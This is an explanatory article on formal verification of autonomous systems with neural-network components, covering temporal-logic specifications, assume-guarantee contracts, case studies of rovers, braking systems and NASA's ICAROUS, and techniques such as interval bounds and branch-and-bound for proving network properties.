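# Formal verification of autonomous systems with learned components, before and after deployment

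## What is checked, and what a formal proof establishes

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, or an exhaustive search, showing that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. Chip manufacturers use it routinely, and software engineers have applied it to compilers, device drivers and operating-system kernels. Researchers now want to use it on autonomous systems (those that act without direct human control), such as driverless cars, inspection drones and underwater vehicles. Much of the software in these systems is ordinary code, but some parts are learning-enabled components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than a programmer's instructions. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) uses the term for any software component that relies on a learning process such as deep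 learning.

### The architecture and where the learned parts sit

A system's architecture consists of its components, the data that pass between them and the order in which they act. In a typical autonomous vehicle, a sensor such as a camera or sonar produces raw readings. A perception network interprets these, for instance by labelling each pixel as obstacle or free space. An estimator combines the labels with earlier readings into a state estimate, which describes the vehicle's likely position and surroundings. A planner chooses the next manoeuvre, and a controller converts this choice into motor commands. The vehicle's movement changes the sensor's next readings, so the chain forms a closed loop.

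One real case is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable while avoiding obstacles. It is one of 11 case studies from a 2024 workshop that Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues include in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026). Neural networks segment the vehicle's sonar images, while behaviour trees, which are structured descriptions of which task to do when, manage the plan. This split is common. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes real autonomous systems as combining logic for goals and planning with learned components for tasks such as perception. Learned components can also be used after perception, as controllers or, more recently, as language models that propose plans. However, machine learning was not central to eight of the 11 workshop cases, so much of the verification of autonomous systems concerns ordinary software.

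A vehicle with a good perception network can still be unsafe. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that information can change or disappear at every boundary between components, so strong benchmark results for one model do not establish how the integrated system behaves.

### The question a verifier answers

Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the basic question as M ⊨ P, or "M satisfies P", where M is the program or model being checked and P is the specification, a property written in a language with exact meaning. For a system that reacts to its surroundings, the left-hand side also includes a description of the environment. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, name the same three inputs and describe the output as yes or no, where a no usually comes with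 a counterexample, a run of the model that violates the property. Since a description of the environment is a set of assumptions A, the claim can also be written A, M ⊨ P, which means that every behaviour of M that respects A satisfies P.

In a small invented example, an underwater vehicle approaches a wall. Once a second, a perception network uses a sonar image to estimate the distance to the wall. If the estimate is above 7 metres, the vehicle advances by 1 metre; otherwise it stays still. The specification is that the true distance d always stays above 5 metres. The assumptions are that the vehicle starts more than 5 metres away and that the estimate is never wrong by more than 1 metre.

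The proof has two cases. If the vehicle stays, d does not change and remains above 5. If it advances, the estimate was above 7, so d was above 6, and after the move d is still above 5. Each step from a distance above 5 therefore ends at a distance above 5, so no sequence of steps can bring the vehicle closer than that. The proof covers infinitely many starting distances and every pattern of errors up to 1 metre. With errors of up to 3 metres, the property fails. In one counterexample, the vehicle is 5.5 metres away, the network reports 8.5, the vehicle advances, and d drops to 4.5.

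This proof replaces the neural network with the bound of 1 metre. Such a bound is an abstraction, a simpler model that stands in for a component during the proof. Whether the real network stays within the bound is a separate and often harder question.

Verifiers automate this kind of reasoning in two main ways. A model checker explores every state the model can reach, often treating large groups of states as one. A theorem prover derives the property from the model's rules, much as in the two cases above.

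### "Always" and "eventually"

Specifications for moving systems usually need temporal logic, a notation for properties over time. Its two basic operators are "always", often written □, and "eventually", written ◇. "Always d > 5" is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. "Eventually d ≤ 8" is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. The vehicle in the example satisfies both. While it is more than 8 metres from the wall, the estimate is above 7 and it keeps advancing, so from 20 metres away it reaches 8 metres after 12 seconds.

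A specification that contains only safety properties can be satisfied trivially, for example by a vehicle that never comes too close to the wall because it never moves. Liveness properties rule out this kind of solution. The operators "always" and "eventually" can also be combined, as in "always, if the vehicle detects a leak, it eventually surfaces".

A violation of a safety property happens at a definite moment, and a recording up to that moment proves it. A liveness property requires that something eventually happen, which no finite recording can refute, since the event might still come later. Engineers who want to test a liveness property therefore tend to add a deadline ("surfaces within 60 seconds"), which turns it into a safety property.

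### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program, and how much its answers can be trusted depends on its method. A sound verifier never declares a property proved when it is false. A complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound.

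Verifiers often give up completeness by using a coarse abstraction. Suppose the network's error never exceeds 1 metre, but the verifier can only prove a bound of 3 metres. It will then fail to prove a property that is true, and its counterexample will contain an error that the network never makes. This abstraction is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes everything the component can do and some things it cannot. Over-approximation keeps the verifier sound. Over-approximating the environment has long worked well for device drivers, but Seshia and colleagues warn that for a car in rush-hour traffic it is likely to produce so many spurious reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

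Soundness also doesn't guarantee that the model is accurate. The vehicle in the example stops instantly on command, and a sound verifier will use that assumption even though a real vehicle drifts.

### Proof, test and monitor

A proof covers all behaviours of the model, while a test covers some behaviours of the real system or of a simulator. A monitor, a program that runs alongside the system, covers only the behaviour now under way.

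To test the underwater vehicle, engineers could put it in a tank, let it approach the wall fifty times and measure how close it comes. These trials include the actual network, the motors and the drift, all of which the proof left out, but they cannot guarantee what happens on the fifty-first approach. Wing notes that checking inputs one by one can never be complete when the set of inputs is large or infinite. A monitor on the same vehicle could compare the network's estimate with a second distance sensor. This would check the assumption behind the proof rather than the specification itself, which is useful because an alarm that sounds only when d has fallen to 5 metres comes too late. Seshia and colleagues recommend choosing assumptions that the system can check efficiently while it runs.

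Seshia and colleagues also use the term "formal verification" for simulation that searches for violations of a formal specification, which others call semi-formal verification. Such a search can find a violation, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

One project described by Farrell and colleagues used all three on a robotic arm for capturing space debris, though machine learning was not central to the system. The engineers wrote 20 requirements, verified the design with a program-proving tool, attached monitors, and ran the arm both in simulation and on a physical testbed. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had injected. The testbed runs also revealed hardware limits affecting requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation.

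Tests can also support a statistical estimate, which is weaker than a proof and stronger than a list of passes. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the failure probability of a network N as

Σ O(x) · 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)],

where the sum runs over all inputs x, O(x) is the probability that x turns up in operation, f(x) is the right answer, and the bracketed term counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If engineers draw 3,000 inputs independently according to O and the network gets all of them right, they can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about one in a thousand (0.999 to the power 3,000 is roughly 0.05). The claim depends on O. If operation brings other inputs than the sample did, the number no longer applies. Bensalem and colleagues nevertheless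 regard guarantees of this statistical kind as the realistic goal, since in their view existing methods do not deliver provable guarantees for systems with learned components.

### The conditions under which a claim holds

Engineers state the intended conditions of use as an operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, follows the engineering society SAE in defining this as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system or one of its features is specifically designed to work. These conditions include weather, geography, time of day and the presence of certain traffic or road features. ASAM, an automotive standards organisation, gives the example of a motorway chauffeur system that works only on a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions. A low-speed shuttle might instead be designed for fixed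 urban routes shared with pedestrians and cyclists.

The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* requires a developer to show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. Farrell and colleagues observe that most deployed autonomous systems work only within a bounded setting, which they consider a deliberate and appropriate choice in many cases.

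An operational design domain describes the world in an engineer's terms, such as "dry motorway". Before a proof can rely on it, someone has to show that it implies the proof's assumption A, a mathematical statement about a component, such as "the estimate is never wrong by more than 1 metre". For a perception network, the evidence for this step is usually data.

### Why learned components resist methods built for written code

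Once training has stopped, a neural network is a fixed function with known weights, as definite as any program, but it is hard to verify because its neurons have no clear individual meanings. In ordinary software, a programmer writes each line for a reason, and a verifier can attach claims to the parts, for example that the variable "speed" is never negative. Wing compares a deep network to a tangle of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely ever to write. Bensalem and colleagues add that this affects testing too, because coverage measures borrowed from software, with neurons in place of program statements, may not correlate with the property the tester cares about.

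The size of modern networks makes verification harder still. According to the same paper, traditional verification is already difficult for programs of several thousand lines, and modern networks have millions or billions of neurons. As of 2023, methods that check whether a small change to the input can change a network's output were limited either in the number of neurons or in the number of input dimensions that could vary.

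The most fundamental problem is writing the specification. Seshia and colleagues ask what one should specify for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. Whether an image shows a pedestrian depends on what is in the street, and nobody has a formula over pixels that captures it. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, call the lack of unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for verification. Bensalem and colleagues see less of a problem for object detection, where one can require an error rate below some threshold. But an error rate is an average, so a network that is right on 99.9% of images may make all of its mistakes on successive images of the same obstacle, and the vehicle could hit it.

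Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the whole system instead. A requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to write and mentions no learned component. The advice is sensible, and the wall example follows it, but the difficulty returns in the proof, which still needs some statement about what the network does.

Wing proposes making the data explicit and asking whether D, M ⊨ P, where D describes both the available data and the unseen data on which the model M will have to work. The property P needs to hold only for data distributions that occur in the real world, but it is hard to say which those are. She also notes that the reasoning may be circular, because assumptions about unseen data may repeat those used to build the model. She suggests checking D by independent statistical means, or starting with a description small enough for a person to inspect and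 refining it from there.

Farrell and colleagues describe symbolic decision-makers, which follow explicit rules, as often more transparent and easier to verify than learned ones, though typically less scalable. For example, researchers have used model checking on the rules a household robot uses to select its behaviour.

### Evidence over the life of a system

Wing describes formal verification as proving properties "once and for all", while Topcu and colleagues state that assurance is "not once and for all". Both are right, because a theorem about a model M under assumptions A stays true but applies to a vehicle only while M and A describe that vehicle and its surroundings. Retraining the perception network or moving to a new harbour can make M or A inaccurate.

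Regulators also ask for evidence from more than one stage. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The proposal for a UN technical regulation, as described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires virtual, track and real-world tests, a documented safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) and monitoring after deployment. It does not list formal proof as a separate requirement, although a manufacturer could use one in the safety case.

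| Stage | Object of the check | Usual means | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design time | A model of the system under stated assumptions; a trained network with fixed weights | Model checking, theorem proving, neural network verification | Proof or counterexample, valid for the model |
| Tests | Selected runs in simulation or on hardware | Scenario tests, searches for failures, field trials | Observed passes and failures; with suitable sampling, an estimated failure rate |
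| Operation | The run now under way; the assumptions behind the proof | Runtime monitors | A verdict on this run, in time for a fallback if the monitor watches the right assumption |
| After an update | The changed component or conditions, and everything that relied on the old ones | New proofs for the affected parts, repeated tests | Fresh proof or estimate; earlier results only where their assumptions still hold |

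## Writing the architecture down as components with assumptions and guarantees

The proof about the underwater vehicle and the wall relied on only one fact about the perception network, that its error never exceeds 1 metre. Engineers extend this idea to a whole architecture by writing down what each component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Together, these assumptions and guarantees are called the component's contract.

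Engineers first elicit the requirements, often from a hazard analysis. They then formalise the requirements in logic and assign them to components. Finally, they prove that each component satisfies its contract, and that the contracts together imply the requirement for the whole system. This last proof uses only the contracts, so it is the same whether a component is a neural network or ordinary code. Each team can check its component with whatever tool suits it.

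### A braking system in three parts

Suppose a car drives at up to 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, starting more than 20 metres away. The requirement is that the car always stays more than 1 metre from the obstacle. Three components are jointly responsible for meeting this requirement.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception network | Daylight and clear weather | Every 0.1 seconds, a distance estimate that is wrong by at most 1 metre |
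| Planner | Estimates that meet the perception guarantee; a speed of at most 10 metres per second | A command for full braking before the car comes within 13 metres of the obstacle |
| Brakes | A dry road; a speed of at most 10 metres per second when the command arrives | A complete stop within 12 metres of the command |

The 12 metres for the brakes include the 2 metres the car covers in the 0.2 seconds before they take hold. The car then decelerates at 5 metres per second squared and stops after another v²/2a = 100/10 = 10 metres.

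The planner's only rule is to command full braking at the first estimate of 15 metres or less. The proof of its contract starts from the last estimate before the command. That estimate was above 15 metres, so the true distance was above 14. The car travels at most 1 metre before the next estimate, so more than 13 metres remain when the planner commands braking. The car then stops within 12 metres, which leaves more than 1 metre.

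The planner's threshold is therefore 15 metres, which allows 12 metres for stopping, 1 metre for travel between readings, 1 metre for perception error and 1 metre of margin.

### The assume–guarantee rule

The general form of this argument is the assume–guarantee rule, where M₁ ∥ M₂ denotes components M₁ and M₂ running together. If A, M₁ ⊨ G₁ and G₁, M₂ ⊨ P, then A, M₁ ∥ M₂ ⊨ P. In words, if M₁ guarantees G₁ under assumption A, and M₂ guarantees P under assumption G₁, then their composition guarantees P under A.

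The rule is valid because every run of the combined system is also a run of component 1. If the surroundings satisfy A, G₁ holds in that run, so component 2 receives inputs that meet its assumption, and P follows. For the car, engineers apply the rule twice, first to join perception to the planner, which gives "braking starts before 13 metres", and then to join this result to the brakes. Facts about the surroundings, such as the speed limit and the dry road, belong to A and remain available to every component.

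The safety argument fails if one component's guarantee is weaker than the assumption another component makes about it. Suppose a new perception network errs by up to 3 metres. When the true distance is 12.1 metres, the network may estimate 15.1, which is above the planner's braking threshold, so the planner does nothing. A tenth of a second later the true distance is 11.1 metres and the planner commands braking, but the car needs 12 metres to stop. Raising the threshold to 17 metres fixes the planner's contract without changing the brakes' contract.

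The rule combines the components' guarantees into a conclusion about the whole system, but it doesn't show that those guarantees hold. If engineers have only tested the network's 1-metre bound, the conclusion about the car depends on those tests, even if they have proved everything else. Such a bound is hard to write and prove for a camera network.

### When assumptions form a circle

The braking argument runs in one direction, from perception to planner to brakes. But autonomous vehicles are closed loops, and two contracts can easily depend on each other. Suppose images blur at speed, so the perception network guarantees an error of at most 1 metre only if the car drives at 10 metres per second or less. The planner guarantees a speed of at most 10 metres per second only if the error is at most 1 metre. Both contracts hold for a car that drives at 20 metres per second with an error of 5 metres,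 because both assumptions are false and neither guarantee applies. The two contracts therefore do not prove that the car is slow and the estimates are accurate.

A time delay can make the argument valid. Suppose the error at each reading depends only on the speed up to that reading, and the planner sets the speed until the next reading using only the estimates so far. If the car starts slowly, the first estimate is accurate, so the planner keeps the speed within its limit until the second reading. The second estimate is then accurate too, and so on by induction.

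This induction works because both guarantees are safety properties. If either failed, there would be a first failure, and the failing component's assumptions would have held until then. The argument doesn't cover guarantees that something will eventually happen, because they have no first moment of failure. For example, if each of two components guarantees to eventually send a message provided that the other eventually sends one, both can wait forever without breaking their contracts.

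### From an English sentence to a checked contract

FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, helps engineers translate requirements from English into logic. Engineers write each requirement in restricted English with fixed fields for the condition, component, timing and response, for example "Whenever estimate <= 15 the planner shall immediately satisfy brake". Each field has an exact meaning, so FRET can convert the sentence into temporal logic, in this case □(estimate ≤ 15 → brake). This removes ambiguity, but if the engineer types 12 instead of 15, the formula will contain the same mistake.

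The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL) describes a system's hardware and software components, their inputs and outputs, and the connections between them. Farrell and colleagues report that in the debris-grasping study, engineers modelled the components in AADL and wrote the requirements in FRET.

AGREE works on AADL models in which engineers have attached assumptions and guarantees to each component and to the complete system. It uses a model checker to establish that each component's assumptions follow from the system's assumptions and the other components' guarantees, and that the components' guarantees together imply the system's guarantee. With the 3-metre network and the old threshold, a checker of this kind would return a counterexample like the one above. AGREE takes each component's contract as given, so someone still has to show that the real component satisfies it.

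*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) applies these steps to a larger system, an inspection rover. From a hazard analysis, engineers derived the requirement that the rover must never run out of battery. They assigned part of it to the battery interface, which has to send the rover to the charging station in time, and part to the reasoning agent, which has to choose the shortest path. CoCoSim, a tool that does for Simulink diagrams roughly what AGREE does for AADL models, confirmed that the component contracts imply the requirement.

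The planner was harder to verify because the model checker could not check its requirements on grids larger than 4 × 4. The engineers therefore wrote a more abstract planner in Event-B, a method based on theorem proving, and proved the requirements for grids of any size. The proof covers the abstract planner, not the one in the Simulink diagram, as Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge.

Engineers also write contracts for learned components. In a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, Collins Aerospace and three partners combined formal contracts for such components with runtime monitors. In their first demonstration, on a Boeing autonomous taxiing platform, they simulated a defect in a learned component, and the monitoring system intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This is evidence that the monitor works, but it doesn't show whether the learned component satisfied its contract.

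### Rovers on Mars and in a nuclear store

The Curiosity rover on Mars depends on a ground team for most decisions, and a message takes 4 to 24 minutes to arrive. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated Curiosity with an agent, a program that chooses the rover's next action. The simulated rover patrols a set of waypoints. It should skip any with high radiation and should not open its arm or mast in strong wind.

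They used a different method for each part:

- **The agent.** AJPF, a model checker for agent programs, confirmed that whenever the agent orders a move to a waypoint, it eventually believes that it is there.
- **The link between agent and surroundings.** With Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, they proved that the agent selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready, and that the rover is never at waypoint B while the radiation there is too high.
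- **Messages to the wheels, arm and mast.** They modelled these in CSP, a notation for communicating processes, and the FDR4 model checker established, for example, that every task sent to the arm eventually brings back a result.
- **Assumptions about the surroundings.** Runtime monitors compared wind and radiation readings with what the Dafny model assumed.

The checks succeeded, but the paper describes no learned component. The agent's property is about what the agent believes, so a rover with slipping wheels could satisfy it while in the wrong place. The team also did not link the separate results, leaving that for future work.

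Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, supplied the missing links for a simpler rover navigation system. They wrote the contracts in first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "there exists". Each contract has the form

A(i) ⇒ ◇G(o),

which means that if the input i satisfies the assumption A, the component eventually produces an output o that satisfies the guarantee G.

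The system is a chain of three components. Detection guarantees that it reports an obstacle at a grid position if one is there. The Planner assumes that these reports are correct and guarantees a set of obstacle-free plans. The Agent assumes that the plans are obstacle-free and guarantees that it chooses the shortest. Applying the assume–guarantee rule twice shows that if Detection receives valid input, the Agent eventually returns the shortest path to the goal.

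The Planner's contract was proved in Event-B, and the Agent's was verified with Gwendolen, a language for programming agents. Detection was tested instead because it might contain a learned component, which, according to the paper, could not be formally verified. The proof about the whole chain therefore depends on test results for Detection, the only part that might be learned.

Luckcuck and colleagues applied a fuller version to a simulated rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. The rover uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework in which programs called nodes exchange messages. They reduced its many nodes to four components and describe none of them as learned, and the Agent component follows plans that a programmer wrote.

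| Component | Main guarantee | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Outputs a single position estimate | Code review | The message format allows only one position at a time |
| Navigation | Reports arrival exactly when the position estimate matches the commanded position | 47 simulated runs | On average 21.4 cm from the goal; worst run 43 cm |
| Agent | Inspects each waypoint and moves to the next; returns to the exit after an orange or red radiation reading, or when no waypoints remain | Model checking with AJPF | Verified for this program and its 12 waypoints |
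| Radiation Sensor | Reports green below 120, orange from 120 and red from 250 | Proof by hand | Proved for a short model program |

Localisation received only a code review because the simulated sensors had no noise, so an experiment would have revealed little. Navigation's worst run missed the goal by 43 centimetres, which exceeds the tolerance of 25 centimetres. The paper concludes from the average that the component meets its contract, but a contract covers every run. The reported standard deviation of 4 millimetres must also be a mistake, since misses of 8 centimetres in the best run and 43 in the worst imply a standard deviation of at least 3.7 centimetres.

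Joining Navigation and the Radiation Sensor to the Agent required a proof that their guarantees imply the Agent's assumption. The proof was easy because the Agent assumes only that the radiation status is red, orange or green, which is true by definition. The implication would hold even if the sensor reported green for a dangerous reading, so only the sensor's own contract protects against that mistake.

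The resulting claim is that if the rover has a unique position and the radiation reading is not negative, the Agent's guarantee eventually holds. "Eventually" sets no deadline, which may be acceptable for a slow inspection but would make a guarantee that a car will brake useless. Luckcuck and colleagues expect later refinements to add exact times. Their rule for components with several inputs also assumes that each output remains available until the others arrive, which users must check themselves.

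The rules exclude contracts that depend on each other in a circle. The rover's contracts satisfy this rule even though its data flow in a loop, with the Agent sending commands to Navigation and Navigation reporting back. Their assumptions are not circular because Navigation assumes something only about the position estimate and the Agent only about the radiation status. Circular assumptions would be harder to avoid in a braking system with tighter links between speed and image quality.

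Luckcuck and colleagues reviewed 56 published verifications of autonomous systems to judge how widely their approach could apply. They considered it applicable to 20. Another 20 concerned swarms or other distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar members, which the approach's rules cannot handle.

### NASA's ICAROUS

ICAROUS is NASA's prototype software architecture for unmanned aircraft. Its modules keep an aircraft away from other traffic, within permitted airspace and on its flight plan. The Cognition module, which consists of state machines and priority rules, determines which task takes priority, and the Guidance module produces the flight commands. The NASA study describes no learned component in the system.

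In *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, Humphrey and Muñoz used the model checker Spin to look for the cause of a fault the developers already knew about. After take-off, the routine that should engage the flight plan did not start, so the developers had added code to run it manually. Humphrey and Muñoz put Cognition, Guidance and the simulator that drives them into a single model, without using contracts, and wrote eight temporal-logic properties, such as "the mission eventually enters the flight phase". The model has a fixed flight plan of length six, and the aircraft can take one to three time steps to reach each waypoint, so Spin has to consider every combination.

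Simulation and Spin's counterexamples led them to three faults in turn. The flight-plan routine was waiting for the mission to enter the flight phase, but no part of the program recorded that it had. Once they corrected this in the model, the routine started but set the flight plan repeatedly. After they fixed that, the landing routine interrupted it before it could run its closing steps. The final model satisfied the properties, but Spin could not fully check that the aircraft reaches all its waypoints in order. The time needed grows exponentially in the worst case with the number of temporal operators, so they checked the order of only the last two waypoints.

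Humphrey and Muñoz then made the same corrections in an experimental version of the real code. The corrected code passed 43 of the development team's 44 integration tests. The failed test is one of nine that involve the Traffic Monitor, a module their model leaves out. They plan to add it and look for a correction that passes every test. A contract for the Traffic Monitor would at least have recorded what the module requires from Cognition, and they could have checked their changes against that contract before running any tests.

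### A language for what a network reports

None of these proofs covers a learned component. To write a contract for one, engineers need to refer to a network's outputs, such as a detected stop sign and a confidence value, without mentioning its neurons. *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a first-order past-time temporal logic for this. "First-order" means formulas can range over objects and values, as in "for every pedestrian". "Past-time" means the temporal operators look back from the present. The most important operator is S, read "since". The formula φ S ψ holds now if ψ held at some moment up to now and φ has held at every moment after that.

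One of their example formulas is

∀t₁ ((time(t₁) ∧ ¬stopped(car1)) → ¬∃t₂ (¬stopped(car1) S (id(stop sign, pr) ∧ time(t₂) ∧ pr ≥ 0.9 ∧ t₁ − t₂ > 0.3))).

The formula means that at every time t₁, if the car is not stopped, then there is no time t₂, more than 0.3 seconds earlier, at which a stop sign was identified with a probability of at least 0.9 and since which the car has never been stopped. More simply, the car has 0.3 seconds to stop after a confident sighting. That deadline is harsh, but a program can check from a recording whether the car met it, since the formula never refers to the future.

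The language can also rule out runs of successive mistakes, which an average error rate permits. Another formula allows at most one missed detection in any X successive frames. With X = 10, a miss in the current frame is acceptable only if the previous nine frames were all correct. Unlike the stop-sign formula, this one depends on the pedestrians' actual positions, so engineers can evaluate it on labelled test recordings but not on the road, where the car has no labels.

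Bensalem and colleagues restrict the language to safety properties. They use it to write requirements for an automated parking system and for a controller that delivers anaesthetic drugs, but report no proofs for either. They accept that formulas that range over unlimited data generally rule out fully automatic verification, in exchange for requirements that engineers can test and monitor.

### Whether separate proofs concern the same property

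Bensalem and colleagues also explain the stop-sign formula in English as meaning that if the car is not stopped, no stop sign has been identified in the last 0.3 seconds. This English version differs from the formula because it forbids the car to move during the first 0.3 seconds after a sighting and lets it drive on afterwards, while the formula allows the car to move during those 0.3 seconds but not afterwards.

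Similar mistakes can occur whenever engineers translate a contract for several tools, which is a serious objection to combining the tools' results. If a model checker proves something slightly different from the Agent's contract, the assume–guarantee rule lacks one of its premises, and the conclusion about the whole system does not follow, even if every tool is sound.

The nuclear rover example has mismatches between its requirements, its contracts and the checks made against them. The Agent's contract requires it to inspect each waypoint it reaches. In the model checker's version, the action "inspect" did not name a waypoint, so the rover could skip waypoint 4, inspect waypoint 5 and still satisfy the property. Luckcuck and colleagues noticed this and verified a second version, which refers to what the Agent believes it has inspected. The Navigation contract concerns whether reported arrival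 agrees with the position estimate, but the simulated runs measured the rover's physical distance from its goal. The first requirement is to inspect every waypoint unless the radiation is high (red), but the Agent's contract also sends the rover to the exit at orange.

Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their contracts and the individual checks is not formal. They argue that a formal link is often difficult or impossible, and that a precise contract still gives every tester and prover the same target. They also generate runtime monitors automatically from the contracts, which may reveal a mistake in a proof when the rover runs. The monitors cover only guarantees, so an assumption about the surroundings can fail without any monitor reporting it directly.

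*Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso et al.) recommends using several methods on each component, because a proof usually covers an abstraction while a test runs the actual code. Agreement between the two makes a translation error less likely, but it offers little protection if the prover and the tester have both misread the contract in the same way.

A stricter answer is to write every contract in one logic and compare them in one tool, as AGREE and CoCoSim do. One component's guarantee can then be checked against the next component's assumption without translation. For the rover planner, however, the engineers had to leave the tool once the grid grew beyond 4 × 4. Evidence about a learned component also usually comes from outside such a tool, and someone has to translate it into a contract. Engineers could instead prove that each translation preserves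 meaning. Luckcuck and colleagues mention systematic mappings between logics but leave them out of scope. Without such a proof or a single logic, the result for the whole system is an engineering argument that uses proofs, and its informal steps need the same scrutiny as any other part of a safety case.

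## Proving a property of one neural network

For a neural network with a contract, let X be the set of inputs that satisfy the assumption and Y the set of outputs that satisfy the guarantee. The property to prove is then

for every x in X, N(x) lies in Y,

where N is the function that the trained network computes. X is usually a box, which gives each input a lower and an upper limit. Y is usually a set of linear inequalities, such as "output 1 is less than output 2". A counterexample is an input in X whose output lies outside Y.

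Each neuron takes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, adds a constant and applies an activation function to the result. Most of the methods below were developed for the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Without activation functions, the network would be one linear function, and a verifier could compute its largest output over a box of inputs directly from the weights. Each ReLU can add a bend to the function, and the largest output is much harder to find when there are many of them.

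### Bounding the output of a small network

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The property to prove is y ≤ 1.2. The inputs to the two ReLUs are z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, works out a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. Here z₁ is largest when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and smallest when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so it lies between −1 and 1. z₂ has the same range. A ReLU turns the range [−1, 1] into [0, 1], and the sum of two numbers in [0, 1] lies in [0, 2]. The bound y ≤ 2 is correct but too weak to prove y ≤ 1.2. For y to reach 2, both z₁ and z₂ would have to equal 1, but z₁ = 1 requires x₂ = 0 and z₂ = 1 requires x₂ = 1. Interval bounds ignore these connections between neurons, and the error tends to grow with every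 layer.

Linear relaxation keeps some of these connections by bounding each neuron with a formula in the inputs instead of a number. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two endpoints:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For l = −1 and u = 1, the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2. Substituting this for both ReLUs gives

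y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 0.5.

The two occurrences of x₂ cancel, and since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 1.5. This bound is tighter than 2 but still above 1.2.

A deeper network also requires lower bounds, because a neuron with a negative weight in the next layer raises the output when its own value falls. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays at or below ReLU(z), so every such slope is sound, though some give tighter final bounds than others. The verifier substitutes these lines backwards from the output until only the inputs remain. It must first do the same for each hidden layer, because it needs a neuron's l and u to draw that neuron's lines. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool α,β-CROWN runs this calculation on graphics processors and tightens the bounds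 by gradient ascent, a method that improves a value in many small steps.

Branch-and-bound removes the remaining error by dividing the problem into cases. The error comes from neurons whose input can have either sign, so the verifier picks one of them and considers each sign separately:

- If z₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU is 0 and y = ReLU(z₂), which is at most 1.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals x₁ − x₂. Using the line for the second ReLU, y ≤ (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which can still reach 1.5. The verifier therefore splits this case again:
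  - If z₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
  - If z₂ ≥ 0, then y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1.

The three cases that needed no further split, called leaves, together cover every input. In each leaf, y is at most 1, which proves the property.

Two ReLUs have four combinations of signs, but the verifier needed only three leaves because the bound for z₁ ≤ 0 was already good enough. In larger networks, a good bound can save the verifier from examining millions of combinations. If it has to split every ReLU, the network is linear in each leaf, and a standard linear-programming solver can settle the leaf exactly. Branch-and-bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, rounding errors aside. For networks with few inputs, tools such as PyRAT can divide the input box into smaller boxes instead.

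Splitting is a slow way to discover that a property is false, so many tools begin with a quick search for counterexamples, for instance by repeatedly changing an input to move the output closer to a violation. If the property had been y ≤ 0.9, such a search could have refuted it by finding any input with x₁ = 1, where y is exactly 1.

### Handing the problem to a general solver

Another approach is to write the network and the negation of the property as one set of constraints and use a general-purpose solver to search for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds. In the example, r₁ and r₂ stand for the outputs of the two ReLUs, and the constraints include z₁ = x₁ − x₂, y = r₁ + r₂ and y > 1.2.

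An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which handles logic combined with arithmetic, treats each ReLU with input z and output r as a choice: either z ≥ 0 and r = z, or z < 0 and r = 0. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the rest of the network consists of linear constraints, which are easy to handle, but these choices quickly cause an exponential increase in the solver's search space.

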